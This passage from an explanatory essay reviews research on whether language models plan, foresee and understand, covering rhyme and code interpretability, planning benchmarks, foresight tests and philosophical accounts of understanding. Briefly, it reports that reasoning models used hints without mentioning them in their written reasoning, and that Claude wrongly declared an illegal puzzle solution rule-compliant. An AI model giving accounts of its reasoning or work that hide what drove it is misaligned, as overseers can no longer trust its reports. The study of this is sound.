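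Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature met both of their criteria. One group of features represented sounds such as "et", and another represented compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the very end. The researchers think that Gemma improvised, and that the sound and the theme together determined the last word.

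A separate experiment supports them. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, gave Gemma-2-2B and the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B verses that were complete except for the end of the last line. In one verse the rhyme word was "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. Adding it at the last position before the missing word raised the probability of "around" in Gemma from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but adding it at any earlier position barely changed the probability.

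In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin reports further tests in which interventions at the line break had no effect in either model. Jacopin describes these models as committing to an answer early, meaning early in the network's layers, not early in the poem. Choosing a word just before writing it doesn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition.

### Planning and model size

The difference between Haiku and Gemma might be due to size, so Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from one family, Qwen-3, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

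Their simplest task requires looking only one word past the next. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun that follows, "accountant". All five models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When the answer was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, and the largest was right more than 80% of the time. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out what came later. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

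Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun. Switching these features off made models do worse where they had correctly written "an". Making them five times as strong drastically improved results where models had wrongly written "a", even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the right answer was "a", neither change had much effect, presumably because a model can get "a" right by default.

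One could object that the "accountant" feature directly favours the token "an", without the network working back from the noun to its article. But when Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker. So the feature acts largely through other features, including some for "a" and "an". Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible. A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", was less successful.

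Couplets require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words with matching vowels count. In most of the couplets they examined, the larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and the model retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

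Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so these features do cause the later rhyme. The words in the middle of the second line changed as well. To test whether these changes helped set up the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words had not prepared for it any better than the original ones. Someone testing for precursor influence could mistake this kind of case for planning.

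In prose, Hanna and Ameisen found planning over a few words. Some couplets had involved features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night". When the researchers activated features of this kind while the models continued 100 simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But only a small minority of outputs were coherent, contained the word and had a suitable lead-up, and the result depended on how strongly the researchers activated the feature.

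The May 2026 study *Where's the Plan?* covers more and larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. It uses pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". While the model continued the first version, the researchers replaced its activity at one position with activity from the second version, then checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". Nearly all the models kept relying on their activity at the last word of the first line, and replacing their activity at the line break had almost no effect. Yet in the largest model of each family, probes could predict the second line's rhyme word much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the next position.

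The exception was Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In its early layers, the activity at the rhyme word determined the rhyme. From about layer 30 of 62, the activity at the line break determined it instead. Replacing that activity in layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, and five attention heads accounted for most of this effect. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are larger and didn't do this. The study used only five pairs of lines, and it counted rhymes without testing whether the words in the middle of the line led up to them. So it shows that Gemma-3-27B passes on the rhyme in advance, which is only the first half of what Hanna and Ameisen require.

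### Planning in code

Planning might help more with code than with verse, because an early choice can make it impossible to finish a program correctly. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the other 36 were unclear.

In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs such as ('English', 88) by the second item. Python counts from zero, so the code needs to refer to the second item as item 1. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, a feature promoting the "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, never wrote the "1", and failed the test. The comma makes sense only if something follows it, so the model seems to have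 chosen it in order to write the "1" later.

Another of their cases is less convincing. The task was to find the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the supposed plan was for the "2" in this formula. Nainani and colleagues trace it back to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. A model like Gemma processes text from left to right, so at that word it had not yet reached the description of what to find. The activity there can't have been a plan for this formula, even though removing it changed the program. The feature may have contributed to a plan that the model formed later, but the intervention doesn't show when that plan was formed.

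Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 tasks in which the instruction-trained version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which that version planned. In the tetrahedral task, the base version had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction training improves a model's choice of targets but doesn't create the ability to plan. With only 13 planned tasks, this is only a reasonable guess, and those tasks may have been harder.

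All of these language models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Among the Qwen-3 models, planning increased with size, so the smaller models' failures are not evidence of what the strongest current models do.

### A by-product of predicting the next word?

A model might carry information about later words only because that information helps predict the next one. In a story set at the seaside, activity related to the sea makes "beach" more likely now and "waves" more likely two sentences later. A probe might predict "waves" from this activity even though the model had stored nothing for later use.

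In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tried to separate the two possibilities by looking for representations that don't help predict the next token. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary of the results, small models showed little sign of information about later tokens, and larger models showed a modest amount.

The by-product explanation works well for many probe results. *Where's the Plan?* raises the possibility that a model writing couplets collects information about the rhyme at the line break just because it attends to the rhyme word from there, and doesn't use that information afterwards. For most of the models in the study, this also fits the intervention results. The by-product explanation fits the capital-of-Texas example too, where "Austin" may be active because it is closely associated with the state.

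The seaside explanation works less well for the rabbit. If the features at Haiku's line break were only left over from choosing the next word, suppressing them shouldn't have changed both the end of the line and the phrase leading up to it. The explanation could cover a general theme of hungry animals, but it doesn't easily account for "green", which came from a different poem and was unrelated to most of the poems in which the researchers planted it. Still, planting a word only shows what the model can do with such a feature, so the evidence for what the model was doing without that intervention comes from suppressing "rabbit".

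However, a model can predict the next word and plan at the same time. The best way to predict "an" before "accountant", for example, is to represent the noun that comes next. Training on next-word prediction therefore doesn't rule out planning, just as model-free training doesn't rule it out in the Sokoban agent.

The training method may explain why latent planning is patchy. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training, a model always continues the real text. If it fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" in the text before it predicts "accountant", so the mistake doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. A model that learns from rewards for its own writing has to continue from its own earlier words, including the bad ones. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on it to plan.

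### Is aiming at one word enough?

Even if Haiku aimed at "rabbit", this may not have been planning. Bush and colleagues, like Gulz, require a planner to evaluate its options before acting. Nobody has shown that Haiku drafts one line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit", then keeps the better one. Both words were active at the line break, but the stronger one may simply have won, as the minus sign did in Gemma's formula, without any comparison of where each would lead.

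On the other hand, someone can choose steps towards a goal without having chosen that goal over others. Suppose a best man knows his toast has to end with the words "the bride", and he makes up the rest while speaking. Most people would say that he planned the ending and improvised the rest, even if he never considered another ending. Haiku seems to have done slightly more than this, because the word it was aiming for had already made a comparison more likely when it wrote "like".

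Choosing "an" before "accountant" is a weaker case of planning, because the model makes only one choice, between two options, and grammar determines the answer. The example meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it could equally be called grammatical agreement with a word that hasn't appeared yet. Calling it planning is harmless as long as nobody concludes that the model can plan a task with many steps, such as organising a conference.

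*What's the plan?*, a 2026 study of rhymes and question answering, gives possible evidence of planning over longer stretches of text. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that justifies that answer. The paper argues that the model must already be considering the answer before it writes the explanation. Here, too, the model writes towards a target. But the target came from the prompt, and an explanation that leads to a suggested answer is weak evidence that the model weighed the alternatives.

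An experiment could test for comparison by blocking the route instead of the goal. A researcher could leave Haiku's "rabbit" features alone but forbid the words that a line ending in "rabbit" would need, such as "like" and "starving". If "habit" replaced "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line, that would suggest the model had checked whether it could reach "rabbit". The Sokoban agent does something similar when it drops a blocked route before moving a box.

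## How well do AI systems plan and foresee in practice?

In a small world with exact rules, a program can check every step of a plan, so it is easy to count how many planning problems a language model solves. Scores have risen very quickly since 2023. It is harder to tell from a score how the model reached its answers. Results on foresight are more mixed, partly because researchers use the word for different abilities.

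### Stacking blocks under false names

Blocksworld is an old AI puzzle in which a solver moves one block at a time until the stacks match a given goal. Only a block with nothing on top of it can be moved. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave language models 600 of these problems, each with three to five blocks. They explained the rules in every prompt and checked the plans with a program. GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 without a worked example.

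The group then replaced the names in the problems with misleading words in one version and random strings in another, but kept the rules the same. GPT-4 solved one problem in the first version and none in the second. With a worked example in the prompt, it solved 26 in the first and 12 in the second. The change makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of the names.

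*PlanBench* (2022), which describes the group's test collection, attributes even GPT-4's successes on the plain problems to pattern matching, because a model that reasoned should also have solved the renamed versions. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were more likely retrieving approximate plans than making them. They also argued that a model can't be reasoning properly on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is.

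A drop in the score doesn't prove this, since people who can plan might also struggle with meaningless names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a more convincing follow-up, in which the group gave models a key for translating the disguised names back. A model that could combine translating with planning should have recovered most of its score with the original names, but GPT-4 reached only 10%.

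The argument about time is weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer, because they can write more when a problem is harder. One of the first, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. But it solved under 24% of a set of problems that each needed at least 20 moves, and it recognised only 27% of impossible problems as impossible.

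*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on much harder problems. It used 360 newly generated problems of eight kinds, including Sokoban, truck deliveries and stacking up to 477 blocks. It compared the models with planning programs that had won an international competition, which were limited to 30 minutes per problem.

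| System | Solved with plain names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores are probably a minimum for what the best models can now do.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle behind the random strings for four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never for the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group than without it. If it had relied on remembering familiar puzzles, the disguise should have hurt it much more on the kinds it didn't recognise.

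This is good evidence that Gemini doesn't depend on familiar names, but it may still depend on familiar methods. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal stacks. That method works from any starting position and requires little comparison of alternatives, so Gulz might call it a ready-made program. In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 of 45 levels, compared with 22 for the best planning programs. The planning programs also use far less computing power and are clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

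### Towers and river crossings

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that AI can't reason. The researchers tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

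Each model did well on puzzles up to a certain size, but its accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were still well below their output limit.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. He credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. In another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Apple had included cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These cases are impossible to solve, but Apple had counted the models' answers to them as failures.

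Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens or predicted that they would. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves. He admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

Lawsen was right about the impossible crossings, and the Apple researchers dropped them from a revised version. Lack of space explains much less of the collapse, which Lawsen himself notes came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Running short of space would make a model stop early, but it wouldn't force an illegal move.

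Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that the length of the answer would matter less, but the model still broke down at about eight disks. It solved river crossings with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but a simple method solves these cases. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the others over, one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where this method doesn't work.

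The Tower of Hanoi has a standard method too, and in one experiment the Apple researchers included it in the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. At least part of their difficulty was therefore in carrying out a long procedure without a slip, rather than in choosing the steps. Even a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the puzzle in only about 77% of attempts with eight disks and about 36% with ten. Random slips don't fully explain the failures, however, because Claude sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

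Later models have the same weakness at greater lengths. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a test with logical circuits that require chains of reasoning of different depths. Without tools, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 solved 10 and 6 out of 10 problems at depth 15, and their performance collapsed at much greater depths. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten problems at depth 15 and did much better on the deeper ones. A person who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi would also lose her place if she had to do 1,023 moves in her head.

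### Forecasts, what-ifs and trial runs

A valid plan can still have consequences that the planner didn't expect. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, give the example of a household robot that opens a window to clear smoke and lets in wind that blows loose papers into a spill. Three recent studies test AI systems for this broader kind of foresight, but each defines it differently.

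*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* defines foresight as the ability to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes accurately before they happen. The researchers chose 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered every forecast before anyone knew the results. The forecasters read anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise more money. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000.

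The researchers measured how well each predicted ranking correlated with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what guessing would give. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74. Three investors with business-school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the pooled judgments of 346 managers scored 0.19. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and Gemini was the best of about 20 models, while that investor was the best of three people. The models also compared the projects two at a time, while the investors had to rank all 30 at once, which may be harder.

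These were real forecasts, so the models can't have remembered the answers. But the task only required prediction. A forecaster could do well without representing several ways a project might turn out, and it didn't use the forecast to decide what to do.

Gong, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Ahead*, define foresight as anticipating and reasoning about complex future possibilities from past observations. This includes answering "what if" questions and weighing possible futures to choose an action. In their benchmark, FSU-QA, a model gets three seconds of video from a car and answers questions about the next few seconds, up to twelve, such as whether the car will change lanes or what would happen if it turned left now.

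GPT-5 scored highest overall, at 48.66%. On the "what if" questions, no model scored above 24.36% without special training. After training on about 18,000 questions of the same kinds, a small model's score on them rose from 5.35% to 50.20%.

The low scores are hard to interpret. Five models scored exactly 14.43% on questions about where another road user would be, the same score they would have got by all giving one standard answer every time. The researchers worked out the "what if" answers by checking whether the car's imagined path crossed the recorded paths of other road users. Recorded drivers can't brake in response, so the official answer may be a collision that a real driver would have avoided. Human experts agreed with 89% of a sample of these answers. The trained model may have learned the researchers' rules for working out answers as well as something about traffic.

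The questions in FSU-QA are also about possible futures, but the model has nothing to decide. Qian and colleagues came closer to testing whether a system uses possible futures to make decisions. They tested agents built on nine models on four kinds of task, including Sokoban, steering a robot arm and crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. Before acting, an agent could try any action in an exact copy of its environment. The copy worked as a perfect world model, so bad predictions can't explain the results.

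GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks, and its average success rate was 47% without access and 48% with it. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Most of the other models also did worse with access, and forcing agents to simulate before acting lowered the average further. Agents that simulated more succeeded less often, though they may have simulated more because they were already stuck. On a separate set of questions about pictures, where the tool generated images of possible scenes, GPT-5 never used it.

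Qian and colleagues found that agents often used a simulation to confirm one favoured guess instead of comparing several options. A basic search program with the same simulation could have tried many sequences of moves across the ice and kept one that worked. The agents could get accurate predictions but used them poorly. They had been given only instructions and examples, and Qian and colleagues suggest that training with the simulation would help. *Thinking Ahead* supports the idea that part of the problem is deciding what to simulate. When Gong and colleagues put predicted video or movements directly into the models' input, the answers often improved.

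### Who did the planning?

AI agents have completed real projects far longer than any of these tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

Somebody or something had to decide what to translate first and how to keep the parts compatible. The old program supplied part of this plan, because it specified what the new one should do and how it was divided up. The engineer could also have set the order of work or stopped Claude when an approach was failing. Valmeekam and colleagues warned in 2023 that when a person keeps pointing out the flaws in a model's plans, the person may be doing the planning. They compared this to Clever Hans.

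But the engineer can't have planned everything. The project averaged nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read, so Claude must have settled most of the details. In Bratman's terms, the engineer may have had a partial plan and left Claude to work out the means. We can't infer from the project's speed and size how much of the plan Claude supplied. To find out, one could repeat the port with a supervisor who may only type "continue".

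A similar question arises when the partner is a program. In what Kambhampati's group calls LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and separate programs check it. If they find a fault, the model gets a description of it and tries again. The group regards the model as a source of ideas and doesn't credit it with planning. The whole loop is the best candidate for the planner, because the model supplies the steps and the checkers work out whether they would lead to the goal.

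In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether draft plans from GPT-4-era models helped LPG, a search program that repairs faulty plans. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from a model's draft than when it started from an empty or random plan. The drafts therefore contained useful information, even though most of them would have failed on their own.

*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that used OpenAI's o3 model to move simulated blocks through a tool interface. It solved 60% to 80% of the solvable problems, depending on the type, and recognised every impossible one. By comparison, o1-preview recognised only 27% of impossible problems, but the problems, the model and the access to tools were all different, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gap.

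A model can also write a search program and run it. The program then compares the possible routes, as navigation software does, but the model chose the method and described the problem. Someone who attributes navigation software's foresight to its engineers should, by the same reasoning, give the model some of the credit here.

### Does the written plan guide the action?

Many agents write a plan or a long piece of reasoning before they act. The Apple experiment with the Tower of Hanoi shows that models can go wrong even with the right procedure written in front of them.

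But written reasoning does affect the answers. Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without it, allowing both the same total amount of text. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On easy puzzles they did no better and sometimes worse, often because they found the solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

A model's written reasoning can help it reach an answer without accurately describing how it got there. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. So although Corrêa and colleagues concluded from Gemini's written reasoning that it didn't recognise four of the eight kinds of disguised planning problem, it could have recognised one without writing that it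 had.

Sometimes a model's answer closely follows its written reasoning, but the reasoning is wrong. Shojaee and colleagues reproduce an attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the river crossing puzzle with only two pairs. The model rejected three legal openings as illegal. It then accepted a sequence whose third move left an actor with the other actor's agent, which the rules forbid, and after checking the sequence it declared it perfect. It gave the same sequence as its final answer and stated that no move had broken this rule.

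## What is understanding, and which internal structures would count as having it?

A person who made Claude's mistake in the river crossing puzzle would know the rule but not grasp how it limits who can get into the boat. Philosophers have tried to work out what this grasp consists of, and some now look for signs of it inside neural networks.

### Connections and changed cases

Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm describes it as seeing how the parts of something depend on one another. On either account, someone can know many facts about a thing without understanding it. A tenant may know her boiler's age, make and water pressure, and that her upstairs radiators are cold. She begins to understand the heating when she sees that the radiators are cold because the pressure is too low.

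A tenant could memorise the manual's explanation that her radiators are cold because the pressure is low, without understanding it. Alison Hills avoids this problem in *Understanding Why* (2015) by treating understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can explain it in her own words and work out what would follow if the reasons were different. If the pressure is normal and the radiators are still cold, a tenant who has only memorised the manual would not know what to check, while one who understands the heating might suspect trapped air.

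These accounts suggest different ways to investigate whether an AI system understands something. If understanding is a grasp of connections, researchers can look inside a network for structures that connect things in the right way. If it is an ability, they can change the case and see whether the system still performs well.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program's structure. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without knowing what any of it means. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program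 can't by itself give the computer understanding either. Unlike Block's lookup table, the rulebook can contain any program, including a trained neural network.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and notes, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, he argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

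Defenders of the systems reply say that the man's report doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, because he might be running a process that understands things he doesn't. He would give the same report if the rules simulated a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle accepted that such a simulation wouldn't understand Chinese either, and many of his critics think this shows that his argument proves too much.

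Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in 2020, about what a system can learn from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in her place. It manages small talk and congratulates the other islander on a catapult he has built for coconuts. Then a bear attacks him, and he asks how to defend himself with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never learned what the words refer to.

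The bear is no longer a good practical test, because people have written so much about bears and sticks that a current language model can give sensible advice about them. But sensible advice doesn't refute Bender and Koller's main claim, which is that words get their meaning from what speakers use them to convey, and that this isn't in the text. Their argument is about systems that learn from text alone, and many models also learn from images.

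Another reply is that the training objective doesn't determine what a network learns. Training to predict the next token rewards whatever lowers the error, which could be a count of which words tend to follow each other or a structure that tracks what the words are about. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think we have to look inside the network to find out which it has learned. We can't infer from the octopus's training that it has learned only surface patterns, though this doesn't show that it understands "bear".

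### A concept and a fact

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding: of concepts, of the state of the world, and of principles. Each level depends on a different kind of connection.

A concept connects the many ways the same thing can appear. One example is Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages. A feature for bridges in general could have done the same, so Anthropic's researchers checked that this one was most active only when the Golden Gate Bridge came up. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly, if at all. When the researchers fixed the feature at a very high level, the model brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

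Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts in the way that things are actually connected. Suppose the bridge feature is active when its activity reaches one of the layers that process each token separately. The layer's weights can turn that activity into a mixture of other features, for example:

0.9 × "in San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

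The numbers are invented, but interventions on real models suggest that these layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts. Because the fact is attached to the feature, the model can recall it from any description that activates the feature.

This is the weakest of the three levels on Kvanvig's or Grimm's account, because both contrast understanding with recalling facts. It would be more informative to change the case, for example by asking about 1900. The bridge did not exist then, so a model that grasped the connection should not place it in San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for the year could block the usual association, but they don't know of anyone who has tested this. They also discuss a small network that keeps track of a changing game board, which is closer to what Grimm means by understanding.

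### A network that adds by rotating

The best evidence that a network can learn a principle comes from modular addition, which is addition on a loop, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a loop of 113 numbers. They gave it the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but never the rule.

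The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by rotating. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. It combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

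cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because going round the circle does that automatically. It then scores each possible answer c by how close it is to that angle:

score(c) = cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

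The right answer, 2, gets the maximum score, 1, but the answers 1 and 3 are close behind at 0.87. To widen the gap, the network does the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. The table includes a second circle that turns 150° per hour.

| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
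| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The problem is worse with 113 numbers, because the two nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 on the slowest circle, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five faster circles. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed the contribution of these five circles from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. Removing everything else slightly improved it. Similar measurements throughout training showed that the network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. The rotating circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new sums hardly changed. Performance jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers because of weight decay,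 a part of training that penalises large weights and so favours compact solutions. Testing the network only on new sums at pass 9,000 would therefore have missed the circuit.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. This account correctly predicted that a network can go back to memorising. Grokking also occurs in tasks other than arithmetic.

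These results support the reply to Bender and Koller about training. The network first memorised and later calculated, although its training objective stayed the same. Networks trained on the same task can also learn different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work that found two, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". The Clock method resembles reading a clock, while the Pizza method is unfamiliar to people.

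Whether the network understands modular addition depends on how much variation we require it to handle. It solves nearly 9,000 sums it never saw in training, which a list of memorised answers could not do. But it can't switch to a ten-hour clock, as someone who understands clock arithmetic could do at once, because its weights fix the size of the loop. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, as opposed to fluid understanding, which is the ability to find a new principle when a new problem comes up.

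### Does the feature stand for the bridge?

A sceptic could say that the bridge feature merely correlates with the bridge. Any system that compresses text well will contain internal quantities that correlate with whatever the text describes, and correlation alone doesn't make them about anything. Beckmann and Queloz draw on recent philosophical work that requires more. For a feature to be about something, it has to help cause the system's behaviour, and the way the system uses it has to explain why the system succeeds.

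The steering test provides some evidence of causation. As with Haiku's "rabbit" features, a more informative test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model still answered questions about the bridge correctly.

Many philosophers also think that a representation must be able to be wrong. When Claude said that it was the bridge, the feature was active although nobody had mentioned the bridge. This counts as a mistake only if the feature has a function. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training gives features functions because it keeps the features that improve predictions, much as evolution keeps useful organs.

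This is a reasonable answer to the charge of mere correlation. It also partly answers Bender and Koller, because the feature responds to pictures as well as words. It wouldn't persuade Searle, who would regard the feature as another symbol the program manipulates.

### Shortcuts alongside principles

Large language models usually rely on several mechanisms working in parallel, which Beckmann and Queloz describe as a "motley mix". For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they help produce 95.

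Researchers have found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but shallow mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if it has absurd premises, such as that all vegetations are institutions. People show a similar bias.

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues partly separated the two kinds of mechanism by removing parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

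Using shortcuts doesn't rule out understanding, since people use them too. But people can often override a hunch by working the problem out, and Beckmann and Queloz find little sign of such central control in language models. So "Does this model understand logic?" may have no single answer. It may understand only in the cases where the logical circuit determines the output, and right answers alone don't show which cases those are.

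### Defining a concept and then misusing it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams test understanding better in people than in AI. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, so a teacher can learn a lot from one question. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person who misunderstands the concept would get them all right. A model that passes the keystone questions but misapplies the concept has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

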